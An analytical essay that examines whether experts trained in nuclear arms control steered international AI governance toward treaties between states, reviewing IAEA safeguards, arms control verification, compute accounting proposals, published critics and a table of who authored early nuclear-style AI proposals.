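# Did nuclear-trained experts push AI governance toward treaties between states?

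## What is the charge, and what would show it to be true?

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, company commitments and international agreements meant to control how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the thinking about international AI governance borrows from the control of nuclear weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating a dangerous technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Others have proposed treaties to limit AI chips the way earlier treaties limited missiles.

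Critics think AI governance has borrowed too much from nuclear arms control. They say that AI is not something governments keep in silos and count, and that rules modelled on arms treaties don't account for the companies that build it or how easily it spreads. This criticism can easily become blame of the specialists who came to AI from nuclear policy and brought their old tools with them. Defenders reply that those tools are among the few concrete things the field has.

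The phrase "nuclear arms control" lumps together arrangements that work quite differently, so the nuclear side has to come first.

### How nuclear controls work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and tacitly worked together to stop it. The resulting bargain was unequal. Five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised not to help anyone else get them. The other members promised not to acquire any and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. All members promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The NPT is mainly about nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop a weapon or a dangerous technology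 from spreading to new holders, and it doesn't limit the size of the five states' arsenals.

A promise not to build nuclear weapons means little unless someone checks it. That is the job of the IAEA, which states founded in 1957. Under its safeguards, a state declares its civilian nuclear material, and plant operators record what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself by weighing and sampling it, and they leave seals and cameras in place so that they don't have to start over on the next visit. A shortfall may mean that somebody has diverted material to a weapons program.

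The IAEA judges how large a shortfall matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which one cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the measurement error can reach 8 kilograms, a full significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also need the seals and cameras to help detect losses that measurement could miss. Nuclear material is the model case of a countable asset, but counting it still takes a lot of work.

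The treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, were arms control in the strict sense, meaning agreed limits between states on weapons or on their testing, deployment or use. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this history to ask whether similar verification would be possible for computers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor New START, in force from 2011, limited the number of long-range weapons instead of banning them. Under New START, each side could deploy 1,550 warheads.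 Negotiation shaped the counting rules as much as engineering did. For example, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

Verification is how parties check whether a commitment is being kept, and it differs between the two systems. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, and James McKeon call the IAEA's work *intra*-state verification, which establishes whether a civilian program inside a state really is civilian. Arms control needs *inter*-state verification, in which each party judges whether the other's observed behavior fits the limits they both accepted. This can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network used to detect nuclear tests. Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI tend to switch between the two kinds of verification without noticing.

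That slip matters a good deal for the charge, because a critic who objects to "arms control for AI" could mean either of two kinds of inspection, and the objections differ. An international inspector who visits a company's data center to see what it is training does a job like an IAEA inspector's. An American official who checks China's chips against an agreed ceiling does a job like a START inspector's. IAEA inspectors work in civilian plants, many of which companies run, so a scheme built on safeguards involves companies from the start.

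None of these institutions is working well. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed text, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. The institutions' role in past successes is also disputed. Panda and Chris LaRoche, in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika carried in Russian translation, point out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs under heavy American pressure, and that Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs over cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. An argument for the nuclear model based on its success therefore needs evidence that the institutions caused that success.

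Deterrence is also an idea inherited from nuclear policy, though it needs no treaty. It means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worthwhile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes the best-known form, mutual assured destruction, in which two states each hold weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither can attack without facing devastating retaliation.

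Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. It comes mainly from specialized chips. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to more actors through copied models, published methods, cheaper training or traded chips. It is fastest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

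### Four claims and a defense

The charge is really several charges, and a person could accept some and reject others. With the defense added, they are:

1. **Origin.** Nuclear-trained experts were the source of the nuclear-style proposals for AI.
2. **Content.** Those proposals rest on states verifying each other, on assets that inspectors can count, and on deterrence.
3. **Neglect.** The proposals leave out companies, diffusion and domestic law.
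4. **Effect.** AI governance moved toward treaties between states as a result.
5. **The defense.** Nuclear practice gave the field concrete proposals, above all compute accounting (keeping and checking records of AI chips and of what runs on them) and commitments that outsiders can check.

The proposals could be badly lopsided even if AI researchers wrote all of them, and nuclear specialists could have written them all without influencing any government.

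A nuclear-trained expert here means a person whose earlier career or training was in nuclear weapons policy, arms control, nonproliferation or safeguards. Chris McGuire clearly qualifies, because he was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control before he turned to chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Altman does not, even though he brings up the IAEA. The definition must be based on careers rather than ideas, because if everyone who proposed an "IAEA for AI" counted as nuclear-trained, the origin claim would be true by definition.

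Testing whether the push for treaties came from nuclear-trained experts requires dates and biographies. The claim would gain support if those experts wrote the earliest and most influential proposals, or if the AI people who wrote them had credited nuclear colleagues. It would count against the claim if AI companies and researchers made the proposals and nuclear specialists arrived afterwards. The mechanism is plausible. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that networks of scientific, government and industry experts shaped nuclear arms control. But some evidence of nuclear specialists moving into AI governance comes too late to support the claim. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students met for a two-day sprint on arms control and AI governance, which led to Wan, Miars and colleagues'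 *Trust but Quantify* (2026). Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*, describes a week in the Bay Area with the first cohort of a program that teaches nuclear policy people about AI. Neither event can explain what Altman said three years earlier.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wrote the early text *The Path to AI Arms Control*, fit the charge because both made their names partly on nuclear strategy. But they open by remarking that many people have already been looking to history for lessons about AI. They seem to have joined an existing discussion, which is weaker evidence for the charge than starting one would be.

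Testing the content claim requires reading the proposals and scoring them separately for mutual checking by states, counted assets and threats, since a proposal can include chip counts without threats, or threats of sabotage without verification. The claim holds if most of the prominent proposals combine all three elements. If they rely on incident reporting, safety testing or the licensing of companies, the claim fails or applies only to one strand of the literature. Panda and McKeon's distinction also matters here, because a proposal for inspectors inside data centers is evidence of borrowing from the nuclear field but not of an arms treaty.

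Neglect is harder to judge fairly. A treaty proposal may say little about companies by oversight, or because it deliberately leaves them to national law. The sensible test is whether the proposal requires states to regulate their own developers, and whether it addresses models that anyone can copy. A much-discussed scheme from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would pass the first part of this test. As Panda and LaRoche describe it, the scheme is modelled on the NPT and would allow only states with sufficiently developed domestic regulation to hold powerful chips. By contrast, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes statutes that cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. If nuclear-trained people never consider this kind of regulation when they write about AI, the neglect claim has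 some support.

The effect claim is that AI governance moved toward treaties and that nuclear thinking caused the move. Evidence of the move would be treaty texts, negotiating mandates, or official talks about limits and how to check them. If the binding rules are in domestic statutes instead, there is no effect to explain. Even if governance has moved toward treaties, that would not show that nuclear thinking was the cause. States founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and Röhrlich notes that every major technology since then has prompted calls for new international laws and organizations. People would probably have proposed AI treaties even without nuclear technology.

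The nuclear comparison can also push governments to race for advanced AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, gives two examples. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program to race for advanced AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In 2025 the US energy secretary called the race "Manhattan Project 2". If the comparison encourages racing as readily as treaties, evidence that governments accepted it does not show that it pushed them toward treaties.

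The defense should face the same standard of proof. It succeeds if there are specific mechanisms that are detailed enough to criticize, can be traced to nuclear practice, and make sense for chips. It fails if "IAEA for AI" is only a label, or if the useful parts came from elsewhere, such as computer security or export control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the kind of work the defense relies on. It starts from problems that AI treaties would plausibly share with nuclear ones, including how to restrict both government and corporate activity, protect secrets, and verify nationwide inventories of dual-use items (things with both civilian and military uses). It also acknowledges that states are likely to be less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on expert interviews to describe detailed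 implementation options and open research problems. So there is detailed work behind the label, but whether the mechanisms would work and whether their useful parts came from nuclear practice are separate questions.

### What the critics have published

The most direct attack comes from Michael Horowitz, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. Their article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues from three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI is general-purpose, while the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb. Second, AI does not depend on a resource that its holders can keep from others. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced ones, but smugglers have moved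 them in large numbers, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

From this Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the nonproliferation regime, which they describe as essentially an export cartel, cannot be copied for AI, because a cartel must control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They are making at least the part of the content claim about countable assets. They are also making the neglect claim, since they think the framework draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. They come near the effect claim when they write that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy away from better solutions. They offer no evidence for that trade-off, and the people who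 design verification schemes might not otherwise be writing consumer product standards.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) accept more of the analogy. They agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few actors control enough compute to build advanced models. But they argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and users can strip out its guardrails cheaply. Private firms also lead AI development, having produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero are therefore making the content claim and a strong version of the neglect claim, centered on diffusion and companies. They predict that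 copying "the nuclear playbook" will fail to prevent the most dangerous uses of AI, but they do not say that governments have already copied it, so they do not make the effect claim.

The point about hard lines is weaker than the rest. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay, and that the thresholds that now look natural came out of long political and technical negotiation. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, though Klyman and Piliero list reprocessing to extract plutonium among the steps with no peaceful purpose. If diplomats partly made the nuclear line, the lack of a ready-made line for AI is a smaller difference than it first appears.

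Neither pair of critics rejects agreements between states. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea convention. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Outer Space Treaty and the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how the two navies behaved, not what ships they owned. They also recommend mandatory risk assessments by companies. Both pairs object to restricting a technology by controlling its ingredients, so critics who cite them against treaties in general attribute to them a claim they did not make.

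Neither pair blames nuclear-trained people, either. Horowitz and Kahn trace the analogy to Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bill Gates and unnamed researchers. Klyman and Piliero name Altman too, along with Elon Musk, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and a group of leading machine learning scientists. Searches of the web, the news and preprint archives turned up no text that blames people with nuclear backgrounds.

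Dodge and Hochberg (2026) come closest to making this charge, but they blame governments. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, they accuse Washington and Beijing of making a category error by treating AI as a weapon suited to "count-and-cap verification logic". The accusation fits Washington badly, since the same section describes the United States as having stripped away regulation to win a race. Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude largely wrote that section and that they edited it.

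Published criticism mostly goes the other way, from nuclear experts to people working on AI. Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, tell people working on AI verification that they admire the technical work but do not always love the nuclear analogies. Nuclear-trained experts could still have shaped the field through staff jobs and private advice, which leave little trace in articles. But those who would claim that nuclear experts pushed AI governance toward treaties have published no evidence for it.

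## Who first proposed governing AI like nuclear technology?

People worried about dangerous technology looked to arms control as a model long before today's chatbots. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He wanted people to give up some of these technologies. According to The Register (2000), which thought the idea impractical, he suggested enforcing this with a verification regime like the one for biological weapons.

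People concerned with AI risk were comparing AI with nuclear weapons by 2009. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) set out how controlling intelligent software would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. He worked with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some writers already wanted regulation to slow AI down. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and sometimes cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a reason to think control was hopeless.

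Others in the same circle continued to write about the subject, including Shulman and Armstrong (2011), who discussed arms races. Brian Tomasik (2013), at the Foundational Research Institute, argued that an AI arms race could make governments take more risks, so charities should consider whether their work affects international cooperation. He also worried that talking about the race too openly might speed it up. In 2015 Katja Grace wrote a study for MIRI about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed.

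Mainstream AI researchers were comparing AI governance to nuclear governance by 2017. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked researchers how to avoid an AI arms race. The roboticist Anca Dragan assumed international treaties would be necessary. Bart Selman, a computer science professor at Cornell, wanted discussions like those held about atomic weapons.

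Someone may have made the comparison earlier. But none of these people is known for previous work in nuclear policy, and they wrote at least six years before Sam Altman brought up the IAEA in the Senate.

### What the research literature takes from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University in Sweden, wrote the most systematic review of this writing. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" or "atoms for peace". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain.

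Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only argued for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. That is sensible for collecting lessons but less so for tracing the idea's origin, because the first criterion could rule out newspaper columns that demand an "IAEA for AI" and say little about the actual IAEA. Such columns are a large part of how the idea spread. Hatz also didn't record the authors' careers, so her 43 works alone can't show how many authors came from nuclear policy.

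She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers can't count on secrecy to buy them time for safety work.
- **International security and strategy.** These authors write about races between rivals, deterrence, and keeping dangerous technology from spreading.
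- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the most familiar model here, although most of the authors who discuss it also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the models are the regulation of nuclear power plants and the law on who pays after an accident, neither of which requires a treaty on weapons.

Drawing on the last of these areas doesn't necessarily mean favoring treaties. Nuclear safety rules require plant operators to show regulators that their plants are safe, and a writer who wants AI companies to do the same for their systems is using a nuclear precedent to argue for domestic law.

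Hatz's main finding is that authors compare AI to nuclear technology for different purposes. Some want a template for governing AI. Others borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help them describe rivalry between states even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. Some cite failed nuclear plans as a warning. Others cite radical proposals from the 1940s to show that serious people once considered giving up national control of a decisive technology, and argue that equally drastic ideas for AI deserve a hearing. Counting references to nuclear history would therefore overstate how many people want AI treaties, since an author may cite a failed nuclear plan to explain why a similar AI plan would fail.

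Hatz works at a center for nuclear disarmament and concludes that research on the comparison is indispensable, so she isn't a neutral judge of its value. Her account of how authors use the comparison is more reliable, because readers can check it against the works she cites.

She also observes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, and that authors often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. This suggests a simple alternative explanation for where the comparison came from. People who believe AI could kill millions look for an earlier technology that could do so, and the bomb is the obvious one, even to people without a background in arms control.

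Over time the literature's focus shifted from the scientists of the 1940s toward the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. Hatz says this arguably reflects AI's rapid development. The arrival of nuclear specialists could also have caused this shift, and her review can't separate the two explanations.

### From military AI to an "IAEA for AI"

The best early evidence that nuclear-trained experts first proposed governing AI like nuclear technology is Edward Geist's *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Geist counts as nuclear-trained because his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, CISAC's *Edward Geist*, lists two nuclear security fellowships and a dissertation comparing Soviet and American civil defense in the Cold War. He thought it was too late to prevent an arms race in military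 AI. To manage it, he proposed that AI and robotics researchers build a security culture, keep watch on new weapons and start "Track II" diplomacy, meaning informal talks between people who don't officially represent their governments. Those talks could lay the foundation for later arms control agreements.

So a nuclear specialist was early, but he wrote about weapons and gave the first task to AI researchers. In his 2019 paper *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas also kept to military uses. He drew on nuclear history to examine the prospects and pitfalls of trying to prevent, channel or contain the militarization of AI, which is very different from proposing an agency to inspect the companies that train large models.

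Patrick Roberts, who had worked on the NPT as an adviser in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, came closer to that in December 2019. His model was "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) wanted the United States to share AI for medicine and agriculture with countries that accepted controls on AI weapons. A system of monitoring and inspection might follow.

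Roberts was nuclear-trained, early to the subject and openly inspired by the NPT, but he preferred building norms and thought the times were unfavorable for new treaties. He wrote that AI code is too diffuse for the NPT's central principles to guide AI governance, and he wanted companies involved from the beginning. His views count against the claim that nuclear-trained experts pushed AI governance toward treaties between states, since his background should make him the best example of it. Hatz doesn't cite his article, which hints that later researchers weren't building on it.

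Simon Chesterman, the dean of law at the National University of Singapore, set out an "IAEA for AI" at length in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021). He imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would coordinate states and enforce global red lines, above all against weaponized or uncontainable AI. He borrowed the IAEA's basic bargain, in which states accept checks in return for shared benefits. He wrote that scientists deeply involved in AI research had been the most vocal in calling for international regulation, and that states tended to follow them. This was two years before the public debate took off, so he can't have been judging by who took part in it later.

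That same year the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a study of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international organization that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, they found that the bomb briefly widened the range of ideas politicians would consider. Between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have looked naive were taken seriously, and influential people considered giving up America's nuclear monopoly. Support then eroded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political maneuvering.

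Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons for AI from both the opening and the failure. They argued that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. They also acknowledged that one historical case is thin evidence. The study matters for the question of origin because it shows that people inside the AI field were studying nuclear history themselves. An AI governance center published it, and Dafoe went on to lead work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

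The idea became popular in the spring of 2023. In *Going Nuclear?*, David Backovsky and Bryson trace the public debate back at least to 6 April, when Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, called for global oversight of AI in Wired. Later that month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel proposed an international agency for AI in The Economist. In May, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked for "something like" an IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence*. In June, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea. CyberScoop's news article from that summer, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, also mentions his endorsement.

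The idea of governing AI like nuclear technology went from a magazine article to the head of the United Nations in about two months, and nearly everyone who promoted it in that time came from the AI field. CyberScoop mentions no nuclear adviser behind OpenAI's text. There may still have been one, but the claim that the idea came from nuclear experts has no evidence behind it from the period when the idea became famous.

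### Who wrote the proposals

The table is a hand-picked sample of a dozen proposals and comparisons from 2009 to 2025, all early or well known and all by authors whose professional backgrounds are public. Two have not come up earlier. Yonadav Shavit proposed ways to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would pair limits on chip exports with shared benefits.

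| Year | Authors | What they took up from nuclear or arms control | Field they came from | Nuclear-trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shulman | Comparison of AI control with nuclear control | AI risk | No |
| 2016 | Geist | Groundwork for arms control of military AI | Nuclear and Cold War history | Yes |
| 2019 | Roberts | Shared benefits in return for limits on AI weapons | Nuclear nonproliferation | Yes |
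| 2021 | Chesterman | An agency modelled on the IAEA | Law | No |
| 2023 | Chowdhury | Global oversight of AI | AI ethics | No |
| 2023 | Marcus and Reuel | An international agency for AI | Cognitive science, computer science | No |
| 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | "Something like" an IAEA | Technology start-ups, machine learning | No |
| 2023 | Shavit | Checks on large training runs | Computer science | No |
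| 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | Arms control talks with China | Nuclear strategy, statecraft | Yes |
| 2024 | O'Keefe | "Chips for Peace" | Law | No |
| 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Deterrence between states that build AI | Machine learning, technology business | No |
| 2025 | Belfield | A scheme modelled on the NPT | Catastrophic risk research | No |

Three of the twelve authors are nuclear-trained. Two of them wrote about military AI, a likely starting point for people from weapons policy. All the public calls for an AI agency in spring 2023 came from people with other backgrounds.

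A different sample of twelve could change the proportion. This one leaves out much of the technical work on how states could check one another's compliance, including papers by Mauricio Baker, Girish Sastry and colleagues, and Akash Wasil and colleagues, as well as RAND's 2025 report on verification and MIRI's 2025 draft agreement. It also omits a widely cited 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues on international institutions. The table is therefore better evidence about who popularized the nuclear model than about who worked out how it would operate.

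Tables of authors also leave out people who influence a text without leading it. Geist is the third of four authors on *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study, so a count of lead authors would omit his work on it. Advisers, reviewers and teachers may not be named at all.

The role of funders is also unclear. CyberScoop interviewed Carl Robichaud, who helped lead a program at Longview Philanthropy that covered both existential risk and nuclear weapons, and whose grants could bring nuclear ideas into AI work. But Robichaud himself was lukewarm about an agency to spread AI's benefits fairly. He liked the idea but couldn't see what market failure it would correct. He said most states value the IAEA because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power plants, and it wasn't clear that they would need an agency's help to get AI.

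His doubts fit a pattern that Backovsky and Bryson described in 2023. They wrote that Chowdhury, Marcus and Altman were promoting an agency like the IAEA, while "experts in the nuclear field" advised the AI community against modelling itself too closely on nuclear governance. They named Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Ian Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik as those experts. If their description is right, the nuclear experts were urging caution, which is the opposite of the charge.

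The description is only partly right. Stewart worked on nonproliferation and Korda tracked nuclear arsenals, so both are nuclear specialists. Kaushik's doctorate is in machine learning, and Drexel and Depp worked on AI and technology policy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. On the AI side, the label of AI ethics expert fits Chowdhury better than Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing the technology. The split is therefore weaker than described. Still, two nuclear specialists joined three people from technology policy in objecting to a proposal from the AI field, which is evidence against the idea that nuclear experts were promoting it.

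In this exchange, Backovsky and Bryson wrote the fullest defense of the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Bryson is a longstanding AI researcher who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. They admired how the IAEA was organized, with a secretariat independent enough to contradict its most powerful member. Its director general did so in 2003, when he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson thought this combination of independence and technical skill mattered more than the physical differences between uranium and software.

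### Who drew whom in

The rival explanation is that AI researchers who feared catastrophe made the nuclear comparison and then brought nuclear experts into the field. The first part is well supported. The second is only partly right, because some nuclear experts entered the field without being invited.

Roberts wrote his article in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, co-chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work. The commission had asked an open question about which international norms for AI the United States should lead in developing, and Roberts drew on his experience with the NPT to answer it.

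The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, where Hatz works, shows that exchange between nuclear and AI work goes both ways. AI was on the center's agenda from the start, as Uppsala University listed it among the center's research fields when the Swedish government assigned the university to create it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2025) later announced a working group on AI governance in January 2025, while the group was still connecting with researchers and looking for funding.

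The group's membership page, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *International AI Governance*, lists Dafoe and Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, as advisers. Both had published work that drew on nuclear history before the group existed, Dafoe on the Baruch Plan and Trager on an adaptation of the NPT. So AI governance specialists who had taught themselves nuclear history were advising a nuclear disarmament center about AI. Hatz, a disarmament scholar, has also co-written research on what local officials in the United States think about AI.

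The working group also organized the April 2026 research sprint on arms control and AI governance, which had 19 teams, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Events & Outreach*. The Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference names eight people who presented results, five of them master's students. One team built an index of how strict verification was in past arms control agreements and compared it with how many states had joined. The sprint looks more like a way to train newcomers than the work of a network of veteran negotiators taking over a field.

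Some of the sprint's output matches the critics' complaint. Josephine Schwab, who used the center's data to study what triggers obligations under nuclear agreements, described AI as a domain with "state-centric development". That description fits nuclear weapons better than AI, since companies build the leading AI models. Another team, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), urged "serious states" to stop waiting for consensus on military AI in UN weapons talks and form a coalition. Arms control data and an arms control center seem to have nudged these authors toward states and treaties, but this effect came late and among people new to the subject.

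In 2026, people in the nuclear field also urged their colleagues to work on AI. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, argues that nuclear policy experts must help shape AI's future, partly because AI experts reportedly trust nongovernmental and international organizations more than private companies. In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey told scholars of nuclear disarmament in *Access is Not Safety* that the summer's events in AI deserved their attention and that their expertise could help. These appeals suggest that nuclear experts were not already leading AI governance.

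Ted Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argued instead that AI researchers have to take a leading role in the research because arms control diplomacy and its technical tools aren't ready for military AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and they addressed their case to a major machine learning conference. They said they drew on the nuclear precedent because the stakes are comparable, rival superpowers left a long record of verified agreements, and ideas from nuclear deterrence are already "shared intuitions within the AI community". If the last point is accurate, they used nuclear language partly because their AI audience was already familiar with it.

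Money may partly explain why nuclear scholars later turned to AI. Stephen Herzog, a professor at the Middlebury Institute, wrote in the abstract for his talk at the June conference that scholars of nuclear disarmament often struggle to get funded and published, while funders and journals are giving more attention to existential risks from AI and climate change. He wanted to show that these dangers are inseparable from nuclear ones, which would keep disarmament central to the study of global risk.

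## What have nuclear-trained experts recommended for AI?

Many nuclear specialists have published advice on AI, but few of those discussed here want a treaty between states. If a career in arms control led people to favor such treaties, most of these specialists should want one for AI. Several argue against the nuclear model, and others would keep parts of it. The best-known call for AI arms control came from two veterans of nuclear strategy, and their article was more cautious than its title.

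### Specialists who doubt the nuclear model

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders asked for "something like" an IAEA. By 9 June, Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist who runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, had responded in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023). He did not object to the IAEA's own safeguards.

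Stewart had doubts about the danger that an AI agency would guard against. People know how a nuclear weapon destroys a city, but in his view nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Governments developed nuclear safeguards because they faced an urgent threat. Stewart concluded that states will act together only after they agree on what the danger is and that it is credible. Hatz also cites his points that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that much of the research takes place outside governments.

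If governments came to share a view of the danger, the argument about agreement would be much weaker, and an AI agency might then make sense.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that safeguards like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would not work for AI, because AI is software with uses everywhere and open-source releases spread it further. Patricia Lewis is a nuclear physicist who directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and later the international security program at Chatham House, a London think tank. Yasmin Afina researched security and technology at the UN institute. They called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credited that success to the materials that bombs require. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar substances,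 and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of these by their distinctive signatures.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Some IAEA methods don't depend on radioactivity and could carry over to AI, such as studying open sources and receiving voluntary reports from states. Afina and Lewis conceded that training AI can take heavy investment and powerful supercomputers. Proposals for counting chips rely on that fact, but Afina and Lewis gave it little weight because people use the resulting systems so widely.

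Their own recommendations began with product regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments before a company puts an AI product on the general market. They also pointed to the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food. Internationally, they wanted a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. It could be a new agency or part of the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules on radio use. They recommended no limits on what states may build, although one of them had headed a UN disarmament institute.

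Afina and Lewis also thought fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. In 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. Someone who disagrees with them about that risk could accept their point about materials and still want international limits.

The evidence is weaker for Matt Korda, whom Backovsky and Bryson listed among the doubters. Hatz cites a 2023 article whose title calls a "Manhattan Project" for AI risk a bad idea, but she credits it to Divyansh Kaushik alone, so it is a poor guide to what Korda thinks.

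### How good was the original?

Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche, both fellows in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, criticize the nuclear model on different grounds. In their September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, as translated by Minval, they accept the usual differences between AI and nuclear technology, but spend much of the essay disputing the success that makes the model attractive.

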